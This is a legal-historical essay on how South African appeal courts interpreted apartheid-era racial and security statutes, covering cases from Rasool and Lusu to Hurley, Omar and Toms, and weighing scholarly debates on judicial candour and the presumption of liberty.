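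Ellmann asks why the judges did less than they could have. A fellow speaker on his panel had suggested that an antislavery ruling would have forced them to question the legitimacy of the entire legal system. Ellmann adds the more ordinary explanation that abolitionist lawyers argued their cases in a way that put judges off. The American Constitution protected slavery in euphemistic but fairly plain terms, so lawyers had to strain its language to claim that it prohibited slavery. Cover thought even the most complete of these arguments ignored the methods judges used. The lawyers also threatened judges with scorn and damnation if they ruled the wrong way, and sometimes seemed to hope that a mob would rescue the prisoner.

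South African lawyers had an easier task in one respect, because they did not face a revered constitution that protected apartheid and could ask judges to apply common-law rules the courts already accepted. They also generally kept to the deferential style customary in South African courts. Ellmann thinks both facts improved their chances.

This is plausible, but it can only be part of the explanation. The Appellate Division had the same common law and no hostile constitution when it decided *Rossouw*, and it still ruled for the police. Ellmann offers the comparison cautiously and does not claim that South African judges performed better overall. He also allows that if only a war could end slavery, the abolitionists' arguments may have been worth making because they polarised opinion, even though they lost in court.

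People who study injustice and law often concentrate on those who disobey in the name of a higher justice. Dyzenhaus also follows Cover in thinking that this concedes too much, because it assumes that the law is whatever the rulers suppose it to be. Calling every liberal reading disobedience makes the same concession. Wacks would reply that he reached his view of the law by argument, not by taking the government's word for it. That is a fair reply, but it raises the question of fit again.

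### Telling an interpretation from a disguise

An outsider cannot know what a judge was thinking, but can ask five questions about the judgment. Three come fairly directly from the cases and the scholars in this debate, and two are inferences from what they wrote.

The oldest test, from *R v Sachs*, is whether the statute's words are reasonably capable of the milder meaning the judge gives them. The Cape court's ruling on the detainee's books meets this test because the 90-day law did not mention books. A judge who overrode Parliament's clearly expressed intentions, as Dyzenhaus once said common law judges might do, would often fail it.

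Dugard's reply to Wacks raises another question: whether the law already recognised the rule before the judge needed it. Courts had recognised the right to a hearing long before Ngwevela asked for one, but no statute or precedent required judges to follow the morality of the white group. This is useful evidence but should not be decisive, because common-law judges do develop new rules. The antislavery judges might have done so honestly if they had explained what they were doing.

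Whether a judge is lying depends on whether he believes the reasons he gives and publishes the reasons he relies on. He may be glad that his reading frustrates apartheid and still believe it is correct, so his motives do not make him a liar. The hard case is a judge who thinks both readings are reasonable. If he agrees with Dugard that the law leaves him a choice, he can say so and explain why he chose liberty. But if he writes that the statute has only one possible meaning, he is misleading his readers, even though his decision is lawful.

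It also seems fair to ask whether the judge would apply the same rule to benefit people he opposes. This is an inference, though Ellmann comes close to it in a footnote about American judges. He argues that if judges may ignore binding precedent whenever they think the moral stakes are high enough, they could do so over abortion, capital punishment, the right to die and much else, leaving little of the system of precedent. The same reasoning applies to a presumption. A judge who insists on a hearing before the Minister bans a communist should also insist on one for a white supremacist. If he wouldn't, he is probably using the rule to help one side.

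The last question, also an inference, is whether a higher body can reverse the result. Parliament could respond to a reading it disliked by passing a clearer Act, so a judge who adopted that reading did not take the final decision away from Parliament. Britain's Human Rights Act of 1998 makes this arrangement more formal. Dyzenhaus explains that judges must strain to interpret statutes compatibly with human rights, and must declare a statute incompatible if they cannot. A minister may then amend the statute, or Parliament may amend it or do nothing. Wacks counts reversal as a reason for despair, because it can make a judge's efforts worthless. He has a point, because the power to reverse a liberal reading makes it less likely to last, though it also makes the reading easier to defend as law.

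Parliament's ability to reverse a judge's decision also depends on the judge's candour. It can correct a published interpretation it dislikes, but it may never learn that a judge has made a false finding of fact. The German judge in Ellmann's example would fail on both candour and sincerity, yet Ellmann still thinks he would have acted rightly. Ogilvie Thompson gave his reasons openly in *Rossouw* and apparently believed them, but that does not make his reading correct.

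## How much room the racial statutes left

Wacks's argument ought to be strongest for the racial statutes, because Parliament passed them to separate people by race and generally gave white people the better share. A judge who read such an Act as requiring equal treatment would seem to be misreading it. Yet the Appellate Division twice read a railway Act that way in the early 1950s, then refused to read the Group Areas Act that way in 1961. When people began to win important cases under the racial statutes again around 1980, they relied more on the wording of the Acts than on any presumption.

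### Separate counters and separate coaches

The idea that officials may separate people if they treat them equally is older than apartheid. In *Minister of Posts and Telegraphs v Rasool* (1934), a majority of the Appellate Division held that the Postmaster General could set up separate post-office counters for "Europeans" and "non-Europeans". Beresford (1995) recounts in *Some still more equal than others in new SA* that Acting Chief Justice Stratford wrote that courts would never tolerate an "absurd" division of the public, such as one based on hair colour, but thought a division by race or language "sensible". Judge de Villiers found it no more unreasonable than having one counter for surnames from A to M and another for N to Z.

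Judge Gardiner dissented. He thought the Postmaster General was plainly responding to white people who disliked contact with others, and that being sent to the "non-European" counter was humiliating. He cited a 1910 case in which a town council had reserved a swimming hole for Europeans and the water below it for Coloured people. The two places were equally good, but the court overturned an African swimmer's conviction because the council had no right to make an act lawful or unlawful depending on a person's colour.

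In *Rasool*, de Villiers compared separating counters by race to separating them by surname. Gardiner had the better argument on this point, since dividing people by surname insults nobody. But the comparison also assumed that both counters offered the same service. Later litigants had little hope of challenging separation itself after *Rasool*, but they could use this assumption to challenge unequal separation.

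A. E. Abdurahman, a Cape Town schoolteacher, challenged segregation on the city's suburban trains. An Act of 1916 and regulations of 1918 already let the railways reserve accommodation by race, but passengers on these trains had always sat where they liked. In August 1948, three months after the National Party won power, the railways reserved some first-class coaches for whites and left the others open to everyone. *Rolling segregation into apartheid* (Pirie, 1990) traces this arrangement to a railway committee's 1946 recommendation. The committee thought black passengers would find it the least offensive option because it formally segregated only the whites.

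Abdurahman was secretary of a committee that resisted the change. At a rally of between 3,000 and 4,000 people in September, he urged the crowd to walk peacefully to the station and then ignore the restrictions. His defence was that he had committed no crime because the restrictions were invalid. A magistrate fined him £5, and he lost his first appeal.

The Act let the railways separate passengers by race but did not say whether they had to treat them equally. It could be read as letting the railways reserve whatever they liked for whites, or as letting them separate the races only if they favoured neither. In May 1950 all five judges of the Appellate Division chose the second reading, relying on the courts' duty to strike down "partial and unequal treatment" that no Act authorised. They accepted that the railways could separate the races, for example by reserving alternate coaches for each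 group. The committee had made the Cape Town arrangement one-sided to avoid giving offence, but the judges held it void because whites could use the whole train and black passengers could not, and because only black passengers could commit a criminal offence by sitting in the wrong place.

Abdurahman's victory changed little at first because Parliament had amended the Act in May 1949, while his case was pending, to let the railways exclude a race from entire trains.

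### *R v Lusu* and the Separate Amenities Act

In August 1952 George Lusu, a 22-year-old labourer, walked into a whites-only waiting room at Cape Town station with ten other people and refused to leave. They were taking part in the Defiance Campaign, in which the African National Congress and its allies deliberately broke apartheid laws. Lusu's lawyer, Sam Kahn, had been the only member of Parliament to protest strongly against the 1949 amendment.

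The magistrate inspected the station. According to Pirie, the three white waiting rooms were one and a half times as big as the two for black passengers in second and third class. Whites had twice as many lavatories, and people in the third-class waiting room could not hear the train announcements. The magistrate acquitted Lusu, and the Crown appealed.

The Crown could win only if the 1949 amendment had authorised inequality. The amendment made the power to separate passengers more explicit, but in March 1953 four of the five appeal judges held that this did not allow one race to be given much worse facilities. Time's *Foreign News* quotes Chief Justice Centlivres as saying that the state had provided the railways "for all its citizens, irrespective of race".

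The decision also helped Zihlangu, who had boarded a white compartment with other protesters the day after Lusu's acquittal. A magistrate had fined him £15 on the ground that the railways could reserve coaches for whites without reserving any for black passengers, and the Cape Supreme Court now allowed his appeal. A few months earlier, Nelson Mandela had acted for one of a group of protesters at Johannesburg station and pointed out that whites could use any staircase while black passengers could not. The same one-sidedness had made the Cape Town coaches unlawful, but the Transvaal judges upheld the conviction. Although the rule was clear, a good deal depended on what a judge counted as *substantial* inequality.

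Parliament's actual intention in 1916 was also in dispute. The dissenting judge in *Lusu* thought that Parliament had never meant to require equal facilities. Swart, the Minister of Justice, later developed this argument in the House, saying that nobody would have dreamed of building equally good stations for every racial group. W. H. Stuart, a veteran member who remembered the 1916 debate, replied that Parliament had not intended unequal treatment. A judge who followed the plain fact approach would have had to decide what legislators had thought 37 years earlier. The majority could apply the presumption without deciding this.

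The judgment came three weeks before a general election. Paul Sauer, the Minister of Transport, told white voters that the "old men" of the court had let black people into every station dining room. After winning the election, the government passed the Reservation of Separate Amenities Act of 1953, which explicitly allowed separate facilities to differ in number or kind. The government did not accept a compromise proposed by the official opposition, which would still have let courts set aside manifestly unreasonable or capricious inequality.

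The new Act excluded the presumption in the way *Abdurahman* had said Parliament could. An honest judge could no longer find that Parliament had left the question of equality open, at least for the facilities the Act covered.

### *Minister of the Interior v Lockhat*

The Group Areas Act divided land by race but did not expressly permit substantially unequal treatment. In *Minister of the Interior v Lockhat* (1961), the Appellate Division had to decide whether the rule in *Abdurahman* therefore applied to the Act.

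The Durban court that first heard the case had read the Act much as the Appellate Division had read the railway Act. It held that Parliament had authorised separation but had not authorised substantial inequality, either expressly or by necessary implication. On this reading, officials could still divide a city by race, but a resident could ask a court to set the division aside if it treated one group much worse than another.

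The Minister appealed and won unanimously. In the passage that Baxter quotes, Judge Holmes called the Act "a colossal social experiment and a long term policy". He reasoned that it necessarily involved moving large numbers of people, so Parliament "must have envisaged" disruption and, within the foreseeable future, "substantial inequalities". He concluded that the Act implied a power to cause them. It was not for the court to decide whether the policy would turn out to be for the common good.

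Holmes had a reasonable ground for distinguishing the railway cases. A government can make two waiting rooms equal by spending more on one, but it cannot give every group the same seafront or the same streets near the city centre. If it has to assign each district to one race, some group will probably do badly, so a court that prohibited all serious inequality might have made the Act unworkable.

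But a necessary implication would have given officials a narrower power than the one he found. The Act could not work without moving people, and perhaps not without some unfairness while new districts were being built, but officials did not need to regularly give whites the best land or move families before they had anywhere to live. The court could have held that the Act permitted only the inequality that careful planning could not avoid. This would have respected Parliament's policy while keeping part of the presumption. It would also have forced judges to examine how officials had divided each city, which the judges may have wanted to avoid.

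Holmes also moved rather quickly from what Parliament foresaw to what it authorised. When Parliament gives the police a power of arrest, it must foresee that some policemen will beat suspects, but nobody infers that it has authorised the beatings. By 1961 Parliament had also shown that it could authorise inequality expressly, as it had for public amenities in 1953. Its failure to do so for group areas was at least some evidence that it had not given officials the same freedom there.

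Baxter considers *Lockhat* the most notorious example of judges protesting that they were powerless to soften the legislation. The government did not need to amend the Act afterwards. By the end of 1972, according to figures the responsible minister gave Parliament, the government had moved 44,885 Coloured, 27,694 Indian and 1,513 white families under the Act.

The decision is good evidence for Wacks's description of the legal system, because the court used the scale of apartheid policy to supply a power that the Act did not state. It is weaker evidence that the law required that reading, because the Durban court had read the same Act the other way, following a unanimous Appellate Division decision only about ten years old.

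### Komani and the right of wives to stay

The pass laws gave officials wide discretion, but they also gave some Africans rights. Under section 10 of a 1945 Act on Africans in urban areas, no African could stay in a city for more than 72 hours without qualifying or having permission. People qualified if they had lived there continuously since birth, worked there "continuously" for one employer for ten years, or lived there lawfully for fifteen. A qualified man's wife also qualified if she had entered the area lawfully and "ordinarily" resided with him.

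The Athlone Advice Office's *Annual Report* (1980) describes how these rules worked in Cape Town, where the office helped people with permits. Police arrested 9,755 people under the rules in the Cape Peninsula in 1979, and the local court dealt with most defendants in about a minute each.

Officials could make it very hard for a wife to qualify, because they also controlled who was allowed to live in the black residential areas. In an earlier Appellate Division case, *S v Mapheele* (1963), a married woman appealed against her conviction for remaining in Paarl, where her husband had worked for the same employer for more than ten years. He lived in the single quarters, and the dispute was over whether she "ordinarily resides" with him. Later courts cited the case for a presumption that an act or state of affairs mentioned in a statute is a *lawful* one. On that reading, a wife who lived with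 her husband without a permit did not "reside" with him. The presumption therefore helped officials, who could prevent her from qualifying by refusing the permit.

Veli Willie Komani and his wife married in 1953. He moved to Cape Town in 1958, and from 1962 she could join him only on temporary visits. During the last of these, in January 1975, officials cancelled her lodger's permit and told her to leave. A regulation under the Act required everyone in a black residential area to have such a permit, and a Cape Town court held that the regulation left her with no right to stay.

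In August 1980 the Appellate Division reversed that decision. It held that the regulation conflicted with Parliament's intention in section 10 and was therefore *ultra vires*, or beyond the powers of the officials who had made it. The Act gave the wife of a qualified man a right to stay, and officials could not make that right depend on a permit they were free to withhold.

The wording of section 10 strongly supports the decision. A separate paragraph let officials admit people who did not otherwise qualify, but required them to consider whether housing was available. The paragraphs on birth, long service and marriage did not mention housing. It seems fair to infer that Parliament said so explicitly when it wanted a housing shortage to keep people out.

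Steyn's view of the judge's role would have allowed this result, because officials had added their own condition to what Parliament enacted and the court held them to the enactment.

### Rikhoto and the meaning of "continuously"

Mehlolo Tom Rikhoto, a machine operator in Germiston, near Johannesburg, had worked for the same employer since 1970. His wife and four children lived six hours away by train in a "homeland", one of the territories to which the government assigned Africans by ethnic group. Under a 1968 regulation, he had to return there every year to sign a new contract before resuming his job. The Christian Science Monitor's *S. African urban blacks told they may live as families* reports that this rule seemed partly intended to stop people like him from qualifying. The government argued that he had not worked "continuously" for ten years because his contract ended every year.

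Rikhoto won in a lower court in 1981 and in the Appellate Division in May 1983. The Supreme Court of South Africa's later judgment in *Black Affairs Administration Board, Western Cape and Another v Mthiya* (1985) summarises the reasoning. Section 10 required a person to have *worked* continuously but did not specify a single contract, so a series of contracts was enough. Work could be continuous despite some absences, since people take leave and fall ill. The court in *Rikhoto* assumed, without deciding, that the employment relationship had to be unbroken, but it found such a relationship in the shared understanding that Rikhoto would return each year after a few weeks' paid rest.

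The judges went further in *Mthiya*. Mthiya had been away from Cape Town three times, for about six, four and eight months, each time with his employer's agreement that he could return. Judge Jansen assumed in the government's favour that no contract had existed during these absences, but held that this did not matter. He imagined two employees who fall ill on the same day and return two months later. After the first month, the employer expects one to recover soon and continues his contract, but dismisses the other because nobody knows how long he will be ill. Jansen thought it would be anomalous for the dismissed employee to lose a right that the other kept, since they had done exactly the same work. Whether an absence broke continuity was a question of degree that depended on its length, its cause and what had been agreed.

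An eight-month absence stretches the ordinary meaning of "continuously", but Jansen did not mention the presumption of liberty. He relied on the words of section 10, earlier decisions and what he took to be Parliament's intention. The Afrikaans text might have helped the government a little, because it applied continuity to the *period* rather than the work, but he thought the difference did not matter.

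*Rikhoto* was potentially a very large defeat for the government. *Review influx control*, a survey of changes in the pass laws during 1983, reports an estimate that 143,000 of 800,000 migrant workers would benefit immediately, and about 30,000 more each year. Because of *Komani*, their wives and children could apparently join them.

The boards that administered the pass laws had refused to apply the 1981 ruling to other workers while they appealed. After losing the appeal, the government went to Parliament, which amended the law in August 1983. Long-serving workers could now apply for a house but had no right to one. A worker's family could live with him only in approved family housing, and only if they could prove they were already living with him before 26 August, when the amendment took effect. On this account, the workers kept their own right to stay, but most could not use it to bring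 their families. Parliament had written into the Act the kind of housing condition that the officials in *Komani* had tried to impose by regulation.

### *S v Govender* and the word "may"

In 1982 the Transvaal Provincial Division heard an appeal by Govender, a woman of Indian descent. A magistrate had convicted her of living in an area reserved for whites and ordered her eviction. By Ellmann's account, she apparently accepted the conviction and appealed only against the eviction order.

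An earlier version of the Group Areas Act provided that a court convicting somebody of this offence "shall" order eviction. Parliament changed the word to "may" in 1966, but magistrates went on ordering eviction automatically for the next sixteen years, and apparently neither judges nor lawyers noticed the change. Judge Richard Goldstone, writing for a court of two, held that the practice should stop, "the sooner ... the better".

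"May" naturally means that the magistrate has a choice, particularly when Parliament has just removed "shall". The government could have argued that "may" sometimes gives an official a power he must use once certain conditions are met, but this is hard to reconcile with the change of wording, which would then have had no purpose.

Goldstone also required magistrates to make "the fullest enquiry" before ordering an eviction, and said they might need to consider personal hardship and whether the family had anywhere else to live. Nothing in the Act said this or ruled it out, and Ellmann notes that Goldstone cited no direct statutory authority for it. Goldstone reasoned from the seriousness of losing a home. A magistrate who knows nothing about a family's circumstances cannot make a sensible choice, so the discretion itself arguably requires some inquiry. But the particular questions he listed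 came from a judgment about what ought to matter.

Lawyers and courts came to treat the case as ruling out eviction unless the family had other accommodation. This was more than Goldstone had said, and it had an enormous effect because so little other accommodation was available. Ellmann reports that prosecutions under the Act ceased in Johannesburg, where people were apparently breaking it most often. Baxter attributes this to a series of decisions by the same court and, in September 1986, still described the prosecutions as halted. So the government had apparently not restored the old practice by then, although Parliament could have done so by changing "may" back to "shall".

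The housing shortage protected families in Johannesburg from eviction because the state had to show that they would have somewhere to go. The following year, the government used the shortage to keep workers' families out of the cities, because applicants needed a house to qualify.

### Which results needed a presumption

Abdurahman and Lusu could not have won without the rule against partial and unequal treatment. The railway Act authorised separation and did not require equality, so a judge who looked only at its words would probably have decided for the railways. Of the cases on the racial statutes, these two best support Dyzenhaus's view that common-law values were part of the law. The Appellate Division applied the rule by nine votes to one across the two cases, and the government had to change the statute to get rid of the rule.

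The decisions in *Komani* and *Rikhoto* did not require a presumption of liberty, and neither did Goldstone's ruling that eviction was discretionary. His requirement of an inquiry into hardship, however, went beyond the text and is closer to the way courts read a right to a hearing into a statute that does not mention one. Wacks's charge of concealed disobedience has little force against decisions that follow the ordinary meaning of an Act. Such decisions also give Dyzenhaus little support, because a judge could have reached them without giving the common law any special weight.

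Whether a judge read section 10 or the eviction clause correctly depends on the words, which a less sympathetic judge can check. His sympathies may well explain why he looked at them closely. The presumptions may still have been at work in the background, with judges noticing helpful words only when they wanted to help. This is plausible, since nobody acted on "may" for sixteen years.

In *Lusu*, a general permission to separate the races did not override the rule of equal treatment, even after Parliament had restated that permission more strongly. Both the presumption and the ordinary reading failed when an Act dealt with the exact point in dispute. The 1953 Act permitted unequal facilities, and the 1983 amendment made family life depend on approved housing. The provision had to be in an Act. Baxter mentions a presidential order to remove a black community from its ancestral land, which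 a court declared unlawful even though Parliament had tried to validate it in advance by a resolution in 1975.

*Lockhat* is the exception because the Group Areas Act did not expressly permit substantial inequality. In 1961 the judges inferred that permission from the size of the scheme, whereas in 1953 the government had needed an Act of Parliament to get it.

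## How much room the security statutes left

In *Lockhat*, the judges relied on the scale of a government policy to infer a power that the Act did not state. Judges in security cases often inferred such powers from an Act's purpose, as in *Rossouw v Sachs*, the 1964 ruling on a detainee's books. Cameron's 2017 lecture groups *Rossouw* with two other Appellate Division decisions on the 90-day law, one about rearresting a detainee and one about bringing a detainee to court to give evidence.

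### Two more cases on the 90-day law

In *Loza v Police Station Commander, Durbanville* (1964), the court held that police with new information could rearrest a detainee whose ninety days had run out and hold him for another ninety. According to Cameron, this made the ninety-day periods indefinitely renewable.

The wording gave the police a fair argument, because Parliament had applied the limit to each arrest rather than to each person. Somebody released in March might turn out in June to know about a different act of sabotage. But the limit would achieve nothing if the police could rearrest a silent detainee immediately after release, and judges normally assume that Parliament had a reason for writing a limit. The requirement of new information helped only a little, since an officer needed only to be of the opinion that a person had information about an offence. The court could instead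 have required the second arrest to concern something the police had been unable to ask about during the first.

In *Schermbrucker v Klindt*, decided on 28 September 1965, the applicant alleged that the police were torturing a detainee and wanted the court to hear from the detainee in person. The 90-day law barred access to detainees without official consent. Three of the five judges held that they had no power to order the police to bring him to court. This followed naturally from the reasoning in *Rossouw*, because a court appearance would interrupt both his isolation and his interrogation.

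Judge Rumpff, quoting Wigmore, based his dissent on what courts need to do justice. If the whole community has a claim to a witness's testimony, a rule that bars visitors from seeing a detainee does not obviously prevent the detainee from appearing before a judge. The law report of the case also contains the rule that nobody should presume a court's powers have been reduced unless Parliament has done so expressly or by clear implication. Counsel in *Nkwentsha v Minister of Law and Order and Another* relied on that rule 23 years later, and added that in ordinary English a court does not have "access" to a witness who appears before it.

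The dissent is more persuasive. The judges in *Rossouw* had accepted that detainees could sue for wrongful treatment after their release, but a right not to be tortured gives little protection if no court can hear the victim until the torture is over. The majority could say that a ban on access would be weak if any relative could get round it by going to court, but a judge could have addressed this by requiring some evidence of torture before sending for the detainee.

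In *Nkwentsha* (1988) the Appellate Division held that judges could order the police to bring an emergency detainee to court to testify. It found this power in an ordinary rule of court about oral evidence and in the court's inherent power to regulate its own procedure. Counsel had distinguished *Schermbrucker* on two grounds. First, both sides in *Schermbrucker* had accepted that the detention was lawful, whereas in *Nkwentsha* its lawfulness was the point in dispute. Second, the emergency regulations were meant to keep order rather than to make detainees talk. Both differences are real, but neither depends on the meaning of "access".

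### *Hurley* and "reason to believe"

By then section 29 of the Internal Security Act had replaced the 90-day law. Baxter, in *Section 29 of the Internal Security Act and the Rule of Law*, called the people detained under it the "most wretched" of the Act's victims. The section let a police officer ranked lieutenant-colonel or above arrest anyone he had "reason to believe" had committed or intended to commit certain offences, chiefly terrorism and subversion, or was withholding information about them. The police could then hold that person for interrogation.

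On 26 August 1985 Colonel Ignatius Coetzee had Gerald Patrick Kearney arrested in Durban. Kearney was the director of Diakonia, an organisation of eight Christian churches. Denis Hurley, the Archbishop of Durban, and Kearney's wife challenged the detention in the Durban and Coast Local Division. In *Hurley and Another v Minister of Law and Order and Another* (1985), Judge Leon declared it unlawful. Coetzee had sworn that he had reason for his suspicions but that his information was too confidential to disclose. He added that he knew withholding it might count against him.

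The government appealed. In *Minister of Law and Order and Others v Hurley and Another* (1986), the government's counsel conceded to the Appellate Division that Coetzee needed actual grounds for his belief, after a judge raised the point. But he maintained that Coetzee was the sole judge of those grounds, so a court had to accept Coetzee's word. When the judges asked whether "has reason to" in section 29 meant the same as "in his opinion there is reason to" in section 28, counsel said yes. This probably weakened his case, because it implied that the drafters had changed the wording between neighbouring sections for no reason.

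Chief Justice Rabie, who wrote the judgment, held that a "reason to believe" is a fact that gives rise to a belief, as a Durban judge had said about similar words in the Insolvency Act. He also held that the grounds had to be reasonable. Section 29 did not contain the word "reasonable", but he thought it "inconceivable" that Parliament would allow such serious consequences for a person on unreasonable grounds. He also pointed to the ordinary law of arrest. The criminal procedure Acts of 1917, 1955 and 1977 had all required reasonable grounds for an arrest without a warrant based on belief or suspicion.

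The rest of the ruling followed from this. As the Appellate Division's *Minister of Law and Order and Others v Pavlicevic* (1989) summarises the ruling, a court could check whether the officer had held the belief on reasonable grounds, and the officer had to prove that he had. Coetzee had given no grounds for the court to check.

Counsel also relied on the ouster clause in section 29(6). He argued that it protected an arrest as soon as the officer said he had acted under section 29, and that the clause would otherwise be superfluous. On that argument, an officer could put an unlawful arrest beyond review by citing the section. Rabie answered that an arrest without the required grounds was not action "in terms of" the section. But in a passage quoted in the Witwatersrand Local Division's *Radebe v Minister of Law and Order and Another* (1986), he accepted that the clause still barred some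 further inquiry once a court had looked into the officer's grounds.

The comparison with *Liversidge* suggests that the statutory wording did not decide these cases. The House of Lords was interpreting "reasonable cause to believe", a stronger phrase than the South African "reason to believe", yet four English judges left the matter to the minister. The South African judges also faced an ouster clause and heard much the same argument about secret sources, but they found a test that a court could apply.

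The judges did not discuss their motives, so any explanation of why a bench with a conservative reputation agreed to this is an inference. The strongest reason is probably that they could reach the result through the ordinary law of arrest, without appealing to any contested idea of justice. The police had also refused to give any grounds, so the court did not have to disagree with an officer's assessment of a real threat. Nor did the ruling stop detention without trial, since an officer who could state good grounds would win. Rabie also knew the Act well, having chaired the commission of inquiry whose report led to it. Steyn, who wanted judges to stay out of Parliament's policy choices, could have accepted nearly all of this reasoning.

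*Pavlicevic* partly shows what the ruling changed in practice. In June 1987 the police ended the emergency detention of Michael Roussos, a railway union official, and immediately rearrested him under section 29. This time a brigadier swore a long affidavit accusing him of taking part in decisions to kidnap and kill workers who had stayed out of a strike. The court then examined whether those accusations were reasonable grounds for suspecting subversion, which the Act defined as doing certain things "with intent to achieve" a political or similar aim.

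The government argued that it was enough if a person foresaw such a result and did not care. Chief Justice Corbett rejected this because it contradicted the statute's words. He added that if the words had been ambiguous, he would have chosen the less onerous meaning, since the offence carried up to twenty years in prison. The presumption therefore only gave extra support to a reading he could already justify from the text.

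### *Omar* and the emergency regulations

Three weeks after *Hurley*, on 12 June 1986, the government declared a national emergency. The detention regulation, reproduced in *Radebe*, allowed a member of the police or armed forces to arrest anyone whose detention was necessary for public order or safety "in the opinion of such member". The Minister could later extend the detention "without hearing any person".

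This was close to the wording that counsel had wanted to read into section 29. Its effect was visible in *Radebe* itself. The police had taken Theophilus Mashiyane, a sound-man for a television news agency, from his girlfriend's room at three in the morning. The warrant officer responsible swore that he honestly thought the detention necessary and that he bore Mashiyane no grudge. He said he had been advised that he did not need to answer further, although Coetzee had tried to say equally little in *Hurley* and lost.

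Some lower courts still required the police to prove they had acted in good faith and with reason for suspicion. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), a ruling that autumn upheld the regulations and President P. W. Botha's authority to make whatever emergency regulations he believed necessary. This left the harder question of whether that authority extended to rights the common law treated as fundamental.

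The dispute over hearings had begun during the earlier, partial emergency of 1985. The original regulation on extending a detention did not mention a hearing, but in *Nkwinti v Commissioner of Police and Others* an Eastern Cape court read in a right to one, much as the Appellate Division had done for banned people in *Ngwevela*. The government retrospectively amended the regulation to exclude a hearing, but the court still set the detention aside because the amendment had come after the parties had joined issue. In *Momoniat v Minister of Law and Order and Others*, other detainees complained that the Minister had extended their detention without giving them any facts or a chance to reply.

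These questions reached the Appellate Division in *Omar v Minister of Law and Order* (1987). Abdullah Omar, a Cape Town lawyer who later became Minister of Justice under Nelson Mandela, was one of several people detained in October 1985. The Mail & Guardian reported that the detainees claimed a right to a hearing before the Minister extended their detention. They also objected to a rule requiring lawyers to get official permission to see detained clients. The court rejected both arguments. The newspaper noted that the judgment nullified an earlier ruling that allowed lawyers to visit emergency detainees as they would any other client in prison.

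The regulations clearly excluded a hearing, but the Public Safety Act, under which the State President made them, did not mention hearings or lawyers. It gave him a general power to make regulations that seemed to him necessary or expedient for public safety, and the majority thought this was wide enough to allow the exclusion. In *Lusu*, by contrast, a general power to separate railway passengers had not included a power to treat them unequally. In *Komani*, officials could not use a regulation to add a condition to a right that Parliament had granted.

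The majority's argument has some force, but it proves only that the Act authorised the interference with ordinary rights that an emergency requires. Emergency powers would be useless if they never allowed such interference, and Parliament plainly knew that. Police may have to arrest somebody without warning him first, but it is much less obvious why they could not let him write to the Minister the following week, or talk to a lawyer about what to write. A court that asked for a *necessary* implication could have allowed arrest without a hearing and still required one before the Minister extended the detention.

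Judge Hoexter dissented alone. *Focus on Omar*, a commentary from the same year, describes a theory close to the one behind his dissent. Under that theory, the government needs "absolutely clear authority" before it can suspend a fundamental right, which according to the commentary creates a kind of implied bill of rights. The majority still required officials to act in good faith and within the broad purposes of the law, but in the commentary's assessment these limits did little to qualify the "carte blanche" that the security forces had received.

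The presumptions survived *Omar*. In August 1988, in *Attorney-General, Eastern Cape v Blom and Others*, the Appellate Division considered a section of the Internal Security Act that let an attorney-general prohibit bail. The Act did not exclude a hearing, so the judges required one. A month later, in *Minister of Law and Order and Another v Swart*, they held an emergency detention invalid because the police had never told the detainee why they were arresting him, even though the sentence in the regulations that gave the power of arrest did not mention reasons. At least on hearings and reasons, the court still interpreted silence in the detainee's favour. The government won in *Omar* because the regulation addressed the point and the judges accepted that as enough, although the Act itself had not addressed it.

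### Vague regulations and a second ouster clause

*Staatspresident v United Democratic Front*, also from 1988, was a challenge to emergency restrictions on the press. A Natal court had set aside some of them for vagueness, a long-established ground for annulling a regulation. But by then the Public Safety Act had its own ouster clause, which barred courts from inquiring into the validity of emergency regulations.

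A lawyer relying on *Hurley* would argue that the clause protected only regulations the State President had power to make. The majority could accept that argument and still decide for the government, because it held that vagueness alone did not put a regulation outside his powers. It treated vagueness as a separate defect, so the clause prevented the courts from acting on it.

This distinction is possible but weak. The purpose of a power to make regulations is to tell people what they must do, and a rule nobody can understand does not do that. A court could have held that Parliament never authorised such rules and that the clause therefore did not cover them. The majority's best reply is the superfluity argument that counsel had used in *Hurley*. If every defect in a regulation shows that its maker went beyond his powers, an ouster clause excludes nothing, and Parliament must have meant to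 exclude something. That is a good reason to give the clause some effect, but it does not explain why the clause should exclude challenges for vagueness, when people faced prosecution if they guessed wrongly what the regulations meant.

Grogan wrote the following year that the Appellate Division might appear to have gone far towards eliminating the role of law under the emergency, but he concluded that judges still had grounds to supervise more vigorously "should they choose to do so".

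### *S v Toms; S v Bruce*

In March 1990, with the emergency still in force, the court had to interpret the penalty for refusing military service. Ivan Toms, a doctor in the townships of Khayelitsha and New Crossroads, had completed his basic service and become a first lieutenant before he refused to serve again. David Bruce, a recent graduate, refused to serve at all. Both objected on non-religious grounds of conscience, but the Defence Act provided alternatives only for religious objectors.

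Under section 126A(1)(a), a man who refused to serve was "liable on conviction to imprisonment" for one and a half times the service he still owed or for 18 months, "whichever is the longer". The trial magistrates thought they had no choice about the length. After a first round of appeals, Toms faced 18 months in prison and Bruce 2,176 days, or almost six years. In *S v Toms; S v Bruce* (1990), the Appellate Division split three to two on whether the section set fixed terms or maximum ones.

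Judge Smalberger, for the majority, started with the presumptions. He held that courts should be free to fit a sentence to the offender unless Parliament took that freedom away in "clear and unmistakable terms". He reasoned that "liable to" normally means "exposed to", and that Parliament could have written "shall be sentenced to" if it had wanted a fixed term. He read "whichever is the longer" as identifying the upper limit. Section 283 of the Criminal Procedure Act supported this reading because it allows a court to give a shorter term to anyone "liable to" imprisonment unless the law prescribes a minimum.

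The government argued that sentencing discretion would defeat the Act's purpose, which was to make men serve. Smalberger replied that the prospect of a long sentence would deter most people even if a judge could shorten it. The Appellate Division failed to give this answer in *Rossouw*. It went directly from a coercive purpose to the most coercive reading, whereas Smalberger asked how much coercion was needed to achieve the purpose.

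Judge Botha based his dissent on the absence of the words "not exceeding" from the disputed penalty provision. The next paragraph, on men who failed to report for service, allowed imprisonment "not exceeding" 18 months, and Parliament had drawn the same contrast elsewhere in the Act. He was therefore sure that Parliament had left the words out deliberately, and the only reason he could think of was to make the sentence compulsory. He considered "liable to" neutral, because one can say that a murderer is liable to be sentenced to death even where the death sentence is compulsory.

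Botha also objected to the majority's method. Smalberger had interpreted the paragraph by itself with the help of the presumptions, and only afterwards asked whether the rest of the Act was clear enough to change his mind. Botha thought this produced a doubt that was "wholly contrived and artificial", because a judge who read all the provisions together would never have felt it. He particularly disliked Smalberger's statement that "whatever the legislature may have intended", it had not made its intention clear enough, because he thought the only question was what the legislature had intended.

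Botha called the provision "wholly repugnant" but said he could avoid it only by rewriting the Act. Judge Kumleben agreed with him that the term was fixed, but held that a court could suspend all of it. Parliament had expressly forbidden suspension in earlier security laws but not in this one, and Kumleben saw no necessary implication that it meant to forbid it here.

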